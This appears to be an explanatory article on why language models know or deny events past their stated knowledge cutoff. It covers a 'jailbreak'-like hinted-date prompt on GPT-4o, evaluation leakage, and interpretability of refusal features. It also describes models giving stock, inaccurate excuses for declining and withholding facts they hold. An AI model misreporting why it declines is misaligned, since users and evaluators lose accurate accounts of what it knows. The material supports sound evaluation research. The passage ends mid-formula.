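# Eliciting Knowledge Past a Language Model's Stated Cutoff with Hinted Dates

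## The Biden–Xi experiment and the terms needed to read it

A large language model produces text by predicting, word by word, how a passage continues, which it learns to do from a very large collection of writing. That collection often ends many months before the model's release, so developers publish a "knowledge cutoff", a date after which users should not expect the model to have information. Researchers also use this date to test forecasting, since events after the cutoff seem to be a fair test of whether a model can predict them. But the cutoff is not a strict limit. A model may answer that an event did not happen, then describe it correctly once its instructions give a later cutoff, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether the new answer comes from its training data or from a good guess.

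The best-known demonstration is a pair of short exchanges with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked the model about a meeting between US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping.

### Two answers to one question

The researchers asked gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the August 2024 version of the model, "When did Biden meet Xi in 2023?" The model answered that there was "no public record of a specific meeting" between the two presidents that year. It added that they might have been in contact through phone calls or multilateral meetings, and that any details would need to be confirmed through reliable news sources. The answer doesn't mention a cutoff and instead makes a claim about the world. That claim was false by August 2024, but it fits the facts as of October 2023.

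They then put one line before the same question: "Your knowledge cutoff is November 2023." The line doesn't mention either president. This time the model began "As of my last update in November 2023" and said there "was a planned meeting" between Biden and Xi. Its next sentence said that the two met on November 15, 2023, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco. The date, event and city are correct.

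Between those two sentences, the answer shifts abruptly from a "planned meeting", which fits text written before 15 November, to "they met", which fits text written afterwards. The model may have drawn on both early coverage and later reports. It could equally have been forecasting the meeting and used the past tense because the question asks when the leaders "did" meet. We can't tell which from the wording alone.

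Paleka and colleagues were making the methodological point that a published cutoff does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users where answers become unreliable. They report that the August 2024 model otherwise behaves as its October 2023 cutoff would predict and denies knowledge of anything from November onward. Yet when given the hint, it mentions a meeting that, by their dating, was not announced until 8 November. Their caption describes the model as "jailbroken". Jailbreaking normally means using a prompt to get a model past restrictions that its developer trained into it, so calling the model jailbroken assumes that the information was there and that only a restriction held it back.

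Paleka and colleagues withdraw much of this claim in a footnote: "We cannot, however, confirm this as a leakage." The press was already discussing a possible November visit by Xi in October 2023, and the model could have picked 15 November as the most likely day. Anyone who cites the example should also cite the footnote. The paper also prints only one answer for each condition and reports no repeated runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently the next time.

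Paleka and colleagues posted the paper on 31 May 2025. It appeared with the same title and abstract at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. A third-party summary of the conference version, PaperNotes' *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, gives the same model version, hinted month and meeting, which suggests that the example went into the proceedings unchanged. The summary also presents the exchange as proof that cutoffs are not a safe boundary for testing, a stronger claim than the footnote supports.

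The difference between remembering and guessing matters to anyone who tests models on events after their cutoff. If a model has already read about those events, the test "grades recall while claiming to grade foresight", as Ye, Dineen and colleagues put it in *Hindcast* (2026).

### Training and the system prompt

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) outlines how the company made its GPT models. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. If GPT-4o's pretraining text included reports of the San Francisco summit, pretraining would have made the model more likely to continue "Biden met Xi on" with "November 15". Pretraining shifts probabilities in this way but does not store an archive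 of dated articles, and the model has no index in which to look up where its knowledge ends.

Post-training covers the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions and to decline some requests. OpenAI's report describes one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model towards outputs that human labelers prefer. GPT-4o's first answer was cautious and advised consulting reliable news sources, which seems to be a result of this stage. Post-training may also add a little newer information. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a published cutoff may refer only to the pretraining data, and developers may gather the user preferences for post-training later.

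A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to tell the model its role, the date and other facts. In the Biden–Xi experiment, it was the single sentence about November 2023. According to a leaked copy that Paleka and colleagues cite, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude.AI also stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. With that prompt, the model could answer correctly about the inauguration without having learned about it in training. The November 2023 hint contains no facts about the Biden–Xi meeting, which makes GPT-4o's second answer interesting.

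A printed transcript may not show everything the model received. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a programmer described sending GPT-4o mini a system message that told it to repeat the text that followed. The programmer had included no text after the instruction, but the model repeatedly wrote, "You are trained on data up to October 2023." A respondent writing on OpenAI's behalf confirmed that the company appends this sentence to system messages for GPT-4o mini, and explained that without it the model is more likely to get recent events wrong.

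Users in the thread also got gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the version used in the Biden–Xi experiment, to produce the same sentence, but OpenAI's confirmation covers only the smaller model. If OpenAI added the sentence for this version too, the run with the hint contained two conflicting cutoffs, October and November, and the answer matched the November one. The transcripts don't show whether OpenAI added it.

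### Stated, effective and hinted cutoffs

The word "cutoff" covers several different dates, and much confusion about this experiment comes from running them together.

The stated cutoff is the date after which a developer, a system prompt or the model itself says that the model has no knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* documentation page lists it as 1 October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked the model, it answered October 2023 without giving a day. A comparison of four OpenAI models in *Agents of Discovery* (2025) gives October 2023 as the end of the pretraining data. These versions are close but not equivalent. The one press report that Paleka and colleagues cite in their footnote is dated 5 October 2023, which is after the date OpenAI lists but within the month the model gave.

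A model's own statement of its cutoff is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it changes with the prompt, like any other output. In one test in the forum thread, a tester used a system message describing whatever came next as a lie. The model replied that its training information ended in January 2022, well over a year before the date in OpenAI's documentation.

The effective cutoff is the date after which a model's measured knowledge of a topic or source drops. It can differ from the stated cutoff and vary by topic, so finding it takes many dated questions, and the Biden–Xi experiment has only one. If GPT-4o did remember the meeting, its training text on that subject reached at least 8 November, but this would not show where its knowledge of other subjects stops. Before this experiment, Danny Halawi, who works on forecasting with language models, had called the October date incorrect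 in a comment quoted in *AI forecasting bots incoming*.

A hinted cutoff is a knowledge cutoff date that an experimenter writes into the prompt, whether or not it is true. In this experiment, it was November 2023. The hint did not change the model's parameters, so whatever GPT-4o had learned about the summit was the same in the run where it denied the meeting and the run where it gave the date.

### Denial, recall, informed guess and fabrication

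A denial is an answer in which the model says that an event is unknown to it or did not happen, whether or not its training data covered the event. GPT-4o's claim that no public record existed is a denial. The definition deliberately leaves out the cause, because a model that never met the event and a model that met it but learned to decline can give the same answer. *The Memorization Problem* (2025), a study of how language models reproduce economic data from their training, warns that one test failing to draw out a memorised fact does not show that the fact is absent, since another prompt may trigger it. A tester therefore cannot treat the denial as proof of ignorance, but the chance that another prompt would work is no reason to think that the model has the knowledge.

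Recall is a correct answer that depends on training text written after the event, or after its details became public. The second condition matters here because officials announce diplomatic meetings in advance. If GPT-4o's answer depended on a training article from 9 November that named the day and the city, it would count as recall, even if the training data included no report of the meeting itself. Such an article would also explain the phrase "planned meeting", but one phrase is weak evidence that the training data included one.

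An informed guess is a correct answer inferred from earlier text, such as schedules and announced plans, or from the wording of the prompt. San Francisco was due to host the APEC leaders in mid-November, so a model with news only up to October could combine that with talk of a visit by Xi and guess a day within the summit. The prompt also helps, because "When did Biden meet Xi in 2023?" presupposes that they met, and the hint suggests November. The presupposition cannot have been enough by itself, since the run without the hint also contained it and produced no date.

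A fabrication is a specific, false answer with no support in the training data. If GPT-4o had said the two presidents were in Geneva on 3 July 2023, with no text behind the claim, that would have been a fabrication. Its actual answer was true, so it was not a fabrication. But a model states fabrications in the same confident past tense as recalled facts, and a prompt that makes the model less cautious may elicit both. A striking correct answer therefore means little without a count of the wrong answers the same prompt produces.

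Temporal leakage occurs when a model uses information from after the date its knowledge is supposed to end. *ExAnte* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning from a past date, defines it as "the unintended use of future knowledge". Knowledge is "future" if it comes from after the tester's intended limit, here October 2023. GPT-4o's second answer leaked if the model recalled the meeting, but not if it worked out the date from October's news, which would make the answer a correct short-range forecast. Because either is possible, Paleka and colleagues could not confirm leakage. Leakage is most concerning in a backtest, a forecasting test on questions whose outcomes the tester already knows. Researchers run backtests because waiting for new events to resolve can take months or years.

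### What the exchange leaves open

The stated cutoff suggests that the model's training data did not cover the Biden–Xi meeting. But the date in the model version's name is almost nine months after the meeting, and the model could have been trained on later material in that time. The model's answers are only indirect evidence of what its training data contained.

Ignorance alone could explain why the model first denied the event. So could a trained habit of declining questions about recent events, or a line in the prompt that gave October as the end of the training data.

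The hint may have led the model to report a stored fact that it would otherwise have declined to give, or it may have made the model more willing to guess. It cannot have added knowledge of the meeting. If the training data contained nothing about the meeting from 8 November or later, the hint can only have prompted a guess, even if the answer reads like a memory. If the data did contain such text, both explanations remain possible, because a model can guess correctly even when it has read about the event.

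## How a model comes to hold facts later than its stated cutoff

If GPT-4o recalled the Biden–Xi meeting, its training data must have included text from November 2023, even though its stated cutoff is October 2023. This can happen without any mistake by the developer, because a stated cutoff may cover only part of the training data, or may mark the last month for which the developer trusts the model's knowledge even though the data includes later text.

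### What a stated cutoff covers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two dates for each model. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The "training data cutoff" is the end of the broader range of training data. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025 but gives January 2025 as its reliable knowledge cutoff. If a user who has seen only the January date asks about an event in April 2025 and gets a correct answer, the event may have been covered in the training data.

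The gap between the two dates is three months for Claude Opus 4.6, five for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for Claude Opus 4.7. It is also zero for newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page gives May 2026 for both dates, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026. These are the company's own statements, and matching dates don't mean the last month is as well covered as earlier ones. People go on writing about an event for years, and a model with a June 2026 cutoff can have been trained on only the first few weeks of writing about an event that month.

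Readers can easily confuse the reliable knowledge cutoff with the training data cutoff. The late October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four current models and refers readers elsewhere for the two separate cutoffs. Anthropic explains that "knowledge cutoff" in its comparison tables means the reliable date, which is the earlier one whenever the two differ. The company's pages have also been inconsistent. The help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, while the developer documentation gives August 2025 as the reliable date and January 2026 as the end of the data. In 2025, Anthropic described the knowledge of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as most reliable up to March 2025, but later documentation lists January 2025 as their reliable date and March 2025 as their training data cutoff. A tester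 who reports a January 2025 cutoff in a paper therefore needs to say which definition and which page the date comes from.

### How later text gets in

A cutoff given only as a month leaves the end date of the data uncertain by up to a month. According to the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the system card that Anthropic published with Claude 4 describes public internet data "as of March 2025". A web crawler could have collected a story from 28 March if it ran until the end of that month, but not if it stopped on the 1st. This uncertainty is too small to explain the Biden–Xi answer, because even a crawl that ran through 31 October 2023 would have missed the official announcement in November.

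Other kinds of data may have no published cutoff date. In the passage that Stanford CRFM quotes, March 2025 applies to the public internet data. The passage gives no end date for the other sources it lists, which are non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and material that Anthropic generated itself.

Some of this material may go into post-training, which can continue after the web collection ends. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports "substantial post-training" for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and lists user data and text generated by other models among their training sources. A user who complains about an outdated answer may mention last week's news. Text generated by a newer model can pass on facts from that model's later training data. Knowledge acquired this way would probably be patchy,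 since a presidential election might come up in thousands of conversations and a regional court ruling in none.

Developers can also resume the first stage of training on newer text, a method called continued pretraining. This risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training damages what the model learned before. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025), which presents a benchmark for locating the end of a model's knowledge, cites this risk and the cost as reasons major updates are rare. When a developer updates a model this way but leaves the old date in its documentation, the model can hold months of news from after its stated cutoff.

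Finally, a developer may serve new parameters under an old name. For Claude models before the 4.6 generation, a short name such as "claude-sonnet-4-0" points to a dated version, while the full identifier always refers to the same snapshot. If researchers record only the product name, later readers may not know which parameters produced the answers.

### The release date as an upper bound

A model's parameters cannot reflect anything written after the developer stopped changing them. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the release date is therefore a hard upper bound on its knowledge. Pęzik and colleagues consider this bound less reliable for models that outsiders can reach only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts to the developer's computers. Outsiders can't inspect those models' parameters, so they have to trust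 that the developer hasn't changed them.

A model might or might not have learned about events between its stated cutoff and its release. Claude Opus 5 has a training data cutoff of May 2026, and Anthropic released it on 24 July, a gap of almost two months. For the GPT-4o version in the Biden–Xi experiment, the gap runs from October 2023 to August 2024. Events after the release are safe to use in a test without search tools, whatever the developer says about the training data.

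The release date has to be that of the exact version, however. Pęzik and colleagues' comparison of models lists DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a release date of 22 January 2025. That date fits the original R1 model, but the suffix 0528 refers to an update from 28 May. Using the January date as the upper bound would set it four months too early.

### Facts that come from the prompt

A model can describe events from after its release if someone includes them in the prompt. According to its *System Prompts* page, Anthropic does this on its website and in its mobile apps but not in the API.

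Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* shows that a prompt can supply facts from months after a model was trained. The model's identifier carries the date 1 October 2025. The 9 November 2026 version of its prompt explains that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access on 12 June to comply with US export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The prompt states that "Claude knows about them only from this notice" and instructs the model to confirm the events if a user asks. Since the parameters are more than eight months older than the suspension, a correct answer about it shows only that the model can use its prompt.

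Like the leaked Claude.AI prompt, this one mentions Donald Trump's inauguration. A correct answer is harder to trace here, because Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025 and very likely covers the event. A tester can check by asking through the API, without Anthropic's prompt. If the model still answers correctly, the fact did not come from the prompt.

Haiku 4.5 also has training data later than the cutoff in its prompt. In that prompt, Anthropic gives the reliable cutoff as the end of January 2025 and instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would. Anthropic's model table lists the model's training data as ending about six months later. If the model answers that it doesn't know about an event from May 2025, it may be following the prompt, even though reports of the event were in its training data.

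### Why the effective cutoff varies by source

The dates above describe what developers collected, not how much of it a model absorbed. To examine the latter, *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that most closely matches the model.

To find that version, they measured perplexity, which expresses how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes, the formula is:

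perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i based on the tokens before it. If the model assigned every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Text that resembles the training data usually has lower perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values in each month and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's monthly averages so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. The month with the lowest value is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, although the low point is sometimes broad and the researchers advise reading it as a range of dates.

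The method recovered the expected date for some models. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were all trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and their perplexity was lowest around that month. In a similar test on New York Times articles, perplexity rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web data ends.

RedPajama, by contrast, best matched Wikipedia article versions from 2019, although its developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training collections and traced such gaps to two causes. First, new releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contain a lot of old material. A crawler in 2023 can still collect an article that another site copied in 2019. Second, the deduplication programs that developers use to remove repeated text can miss near-duplicates, such as two versions of an article with small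 differences. Many old versions may then remain alongside a single new one and have more influence on what the model learns.

Text can enter a model's training data even when developers try to exclude it. Falcon's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from the RefinedWeb dataset, but other sites had copied its articles. As a result, FalconRW, which was trained only on RefinedWeb, still best matched the version of Wikipedia from around January 2020.

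In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, stresses that the researchers could check their explanation because OLMo's training data is public. They also tried the method on some closed models but could not verify those results. The measurements are now mostly of historical value because they cover models from 2024 and earlier. They mainly document knowledge that is older than the stated cutoff, the opposite of what the Biden–Xi experiment seems to show. But the explanation applies to both older and newer knowledge, since how well a model knows a fact depends on how much text about it is in the training data, which no single date captures.

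### Measuring the boundary with dated questions

Perplexity tests need access to a model's token probabilities, which closed models often don't provide. Pęzik and colleagues instead asked models about the news. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. DeepSeek-V3 then drafted about 8,400 candidate questions. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven per week, that they judged impossible to answer accurately before the press reported the event.

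This selection removes many questions that a model could answer with an informed guess. The researchers rejected questions such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which can be answered from a calendar, but considered the date of the actor Adan Canto's death acceptable. Slightly over half of the final questions come from two British outlets, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, so the results apply to knowledge of English-language news and may not hold for other subjects.

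Every model received the same instruction to give a concise answer without comments, followed by "Don't speculate. If you don't know the answer, simply write 'I don't know'." DeepSeek-V3 then compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap or 2 for full agreement. In a separate pass, it marked refusals and evasive answers. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.81 and 0.83. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

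To turn the scores into dates, the researchers used an algorithm called Pruned Exact Linear Time (PELT). It divides the sequence of scores into segments so as to minimise this total:

Σ cost(segment) + β × number of changepoints

The cost function is low when the scores within a segment stay close to their average. The penalty β makes the algorithm less likely to add a changepoint for every small fluctuation. PELT doesn't fix the number of changepoints in advance, so it can find several partial drops in one model.

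Grok-4, from xAI, gave the clearest result. Its score averaged 1.67 out of 2 before the changepoints that PELT placed on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, and its refusals then rose from 6.5% to 77%. These dates fit xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. When asked for its cutoff, Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early.

Claude Sonnet 4 had changepoints in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05, and its refusal rate rose from 28.7% to 46.8% and then to 95.1%. The December date is close to Anthropic's reliable cutoff of January 2025. To explain the earlier drop, Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of newer text.

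Their own results give reason to doubt that explanation. The earliest changepoint falls on 19 or 26 February 2023 for at least eleven models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon. It seems unlikely that so many companies ended a training stage in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or all the developers may have had less news text to collect from then on. Harder questions alone wouldn't explain why Grok-4's scores don't drop then. A changepoint is evidence of a change in scores and doesn't identify a stage of training.

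GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had one changepoint, in September 2023. Pęzik and colleagues give its declared cutoff as July 2024, ten months later. Its average before the changepoint was only 0.72, so it was a weak source of news even for years that its training data certainly covered. The training data may have included later text that the model didn't learn well enough to answer detailed questions. The model refused only 32.2% of questions after the changepoint. It named September 2021 as its own cutoff.

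A model's size can also shift the measured date. Google states a cutoff of August 2024 for both the 27- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. PELT detected the last drop in May 2024 for the larger model and in January 2024 for the smaller one, whose average was already only 0.36 before the drop.

### Errors in both directions

The following comparison draws on the results of Pęzik and colleagues. The developers' dates are the ones that the researchers list.

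| Model | Cutoff named by the model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Measured changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Oct or Nov 2023 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Grok-3 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024 | Dec 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Apr 2024 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Sep 2021 | Jul 2024 | Sep 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021, Apr 2022 |

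Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS-120B lose accuracy months before their stated cutoffs, and Grok-3 loses accuracy about a month after its stated cutoff. A model's own answer about its cutoff can be too early, as with both Grok models, or too late, as with Llama 3.3. For the GPT-4o version in the Biden–Xi experiment, the stated cutoff, the model's own answer and the drop in accuracy all fall in October 2023.

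GPT-3.5 Turbo comes closest to what the Biden–Xi experiment suggests. Its scores drop in September 2021, the stated cutoff, and again in April 2022. The later drop implies that the model still correctly answered some questions about the seven months in between. Training text from after the stated cutoff would explain this, but so would easier questions about those months.

The benchmark cannot rule out that a model knows individual facts from after its last changepoint, because PELT detects shifts in average scores. Occasional full marks after that date are also hard to interpret, because a guesser has a 50% chance of naming the winner of a tennis semi-final, and the grading model may reward a wrong but plausible answer. A continually pretrained version of Mistral Small 3.2 earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) about events after its cutoff, which Pęzik and colleagues attribute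 to guesses and grading errors. The original Mistral model declined nearly all questions about 2025 and got all 15 of its attempts wrong, so its low score is weak evidence of how it would have done on the questions it declined.

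## Why a model denies events it may have seen

A model that has only been pretrained seldom declines a question, because it continues text and a plausible continuation usually contains an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) approximated this situation with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without conversational formatting, the model continued with "Pickleball", a guess about a name it doesn't recognise. When asked for Batkin's sport in the conversational format, it apologised and answered that it could find no definitive record of him. The model's parameters were the same in both runs, but post-training had taught it to decline when responding as an assistant.

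### How post-training teaches a model to decline

Meta describes one way of teaching this habit in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The developers took snippets of pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each. They sampled several answers to each question from the model and graded them. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, they had Llama 3 write a refusal and used it as a training example. They wanted the model to answer only questions it had knowledge about.

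The snippets came from the pretraining data, so the model had already seen the answers it got wrong. This method therefore teaches a model to decline some questions that its training text covered. The model has to generalise from those examples, since it can't check a new question against the text. Questions about recent events are likely to resemble the examples, because people had written little about those events when the developer collected the data.

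If the example answers to questions about recent news begin "as of my last update", the model learns to produce that phrase, and often a date, along with the refusal. GPT-4 users noticed this in *New knowledge cutoff date*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One user reported that GPT-4 sometimes gave its latest update as March 2022, and at other times as January 2022 or September 2021. The same user called GPT-4 "so over-trained on denying answers" that it inserted cutoff dates when the system prompt contained none. Another reported accurate answers about the 2022 World Cup and Python 3.11, both from late 2022. These are users' impressions, and OpenAI may have added text to the prompt that they couldn't see, as it did for GPT-4o mini.

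Other parts of training push the opposite way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that this preference carries over into the scores used in post-training. Developers probably balance these pressures differently, which may be why, in Pęzik and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B refused about a third of the questions after its last changepoint while Claude Sonnet 4 refused nearly all of them.

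A date in the system prompt can make a model decline to answer. If the prompt gives an October 2023 cutoff and the user asks about November 2023, the model becomes likely to refuse and cite the cutoff, even if it would probably have answered without that date.

### Why developers state a cutoff in the prompt

Developers have a good reason to encourage such refusals. In June 2024, President Emmanuel Macron called a snap parliamentary election in France. Anthropic's model at the time had training data only through April, when the next such election was still due in 2027. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) explains that questions about an election unknown to the model could produce confusing responses, so the company stated the cutoff date in the system prompt and in a website banner. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) had announced the prompt change that October, along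 with a pop-up offering to send US users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information.

Anthropic reports that the change helped users understand the model's limits but gives no measurements. Its before-and-after example also compares two models, an older Claude Opus without the new prompt and a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet with it. The new model could account for some or all of the difference.

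In the French case, declining was right because the training data contained nothing about the election. But if the date in the system prompt is too early, the same sentence discourages correct answers about months that the training data covered.

### The June 2024 date in gpt-5.4's prompt

This seems to have happened with an OpenAI model in 2026, although the evidence consists of forum reports. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a developer posting as dmarkin wrote that gpt-5.4 and its dated version, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, gave June 2024 as their knowledge cutoff. The models attributed the date to their system prompt and declined to "state reliably" any later facts. According to dmarkin, OpenAI places this prompt, which also contains the current date, before every API request, separately from any system prompt the developer writes.

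Another user in the thread reported getting news up to June 2025 from gpt-5.4 without web search. A further reply noted that OpenAI's documentation gives 31 August 2025 as the cutoff, fourteen months later than the date in the reported prompt. The same user reproduced the behaviour, suggested that the platform's prompt might be influencing it and promised to raise the matter "with the team". This sounds like a member of OpenAI's staff, but the reply does not confirm what the prompt contained, and the thread records no fix.

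Most of the evidence about the hidden prompt is the model's own account, which could be wrong. The user who got news from 2025 posted no questions or transcripts, so some of those answers may have been guesses. If the reports are accurate, though, gpt-5.4 had learned about a year of news that one line of text sometimes kept it from discussing. They would also show that such a line doesn't block every answer, since one user got later news from the same model.

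### Absent, weak and withheld knowledge

A denial can come from absent knowledge, weak knowledge or withheld knowledge, and each would respond differently to a hinted cutoff.

A model lacks knowledge of an event when its training data contained nothing about it. A model with data through April 2024 could not have learned that Macron would call an election in June, so a hinted cutoff of July 2024 could at most make it guess.

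A model knows an event weakly when its training data mentioned the event too rarely for the correct answer to stand out from the alternatives. The model then declines to answer, although no setting specifies a minimum confidence for answering. It assigns some probability to beginning with a refusal, and post-training raises that probability for questions the model tends to get wrong. Anything that lowers the probability, possibly including a hint, could lead the model to state a weakly learned fact, but also to make mistakes about others it learned just as weakly.

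A model withholds knowledge when it would answer correctly without a stated cutoff but declines because of one. This can happen only if something places the event after the cutoff. The question itself can supply the date, as in one about "the election of June 2024". The question put to GPT-4o named only the year 2023, most of which fell before the model's stated cutoff, so if GPT-4o withheld the Biden–Xi meeting because of the date, its parameters must already have linked the meeting to November.

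A refusal rate mixes all of these together. Suppose that a is the share of test questions about absent facts, w the share about weakly learned facts and s the share about facts that the model could state reliably if no date held it back. The shares add up to 1, and each group has its own probability of refusal, r:

refusal rate = a × rₐ + w × r_w + s × r_s

A tester who sees only the total number of refusals can't tell whether a model lacks the facts or is withholding them. Suppose two models each refuse 80 of 100 questions. One never learned the 80 facts, while the other learned all of them but declines because of a date in its prompt. Accuracy on the 20 answered questions doesn't help, since it doesn't measure what either model knows about the other 80. Even a model that refuses 95% of questions about the months after a changepoint may still know a good deal about those months.

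The reason a model gives for declining is also poor evidence of why it declined. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 2B where a player named Leo Barnhorst was born. The model answered Berlin, although earlier tests had classed Barnhorst as unknown to it. When they strengthened an internal signal associated with unfamiliar names, the model instead replied that it had no access to "real-time information, including personal details like birthplaces". Its access to information was the same both times, and a birthplace isn't real-time information, so the reply was a stock excuse. "My knowledge ends in October 2023" could be one too.

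### Signals that promote or suppress a refusal

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, partly explains how refusals arise. Lindsey and colleagues built a simplified substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku out of "features", components that each respond to a recognisable idea, and traced which features influenced an answer. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for familiar people and topics suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because the "can't answer" features are suppressed, but they stay active when it is asked about Michael Batkin, and it apologises.

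To test this account, the researchers changed the features in the real model. When they activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". The circuit can therefore produce either a refusal or a fabrication, depending on how strongly the model treats a question as familiar.

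A model can also recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and suppressing them eventually led it to refuse. Biden and Xi are at least as familiar as Karpathy, so if GPT-4o works similarly, their names should have pushed it towards answering. In that case, its denial had another cause, such as the unfamiliar meeting or the stated date.

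The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the researchers had to use interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Ferrando and colleagues found similar signals in two Gemma 2 models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into components, to find components that respond mainly to known or mainly to unknown entities. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" component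 made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Removing that component from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B, so it may be easier to cause a refusal than to prevent one.

For Gemma, the researchers used autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a ready-made collection trained on the base model, before post-training. Yet the component also changed refusals in the chat version. The researchers conclude that pretraining already produces a signal for unfamiliar names, which post-training then connects to refusals.

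They also ran a small test using 283 titles of songs that came out after August 2024, when all three models were already public. The "unknown" component responded to 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the "known" component responded to 6%, 22% and 13.4%. The "unknown" component responded more often in every model but still missed many new songs, perhaps because new titles reuse old phrases. If used to detect events after the cutoff, it would make frequent mistakes in both directions.

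Neither study put a cutoff date in the prompt. A stated date might act through the same components, through others that represent time, or through the model's tendency to follow instructions. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain. If this holds more widely, a prompt could change how often a model declines to answer without changing its internal assessment of whether the question has an answer.

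### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model can also fail to state a fact without refusing. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared what three open-weight models express with what a reader of their internal activity can find. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. They then scored every answer and calculated:

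K = correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all correct–incorrect pairs

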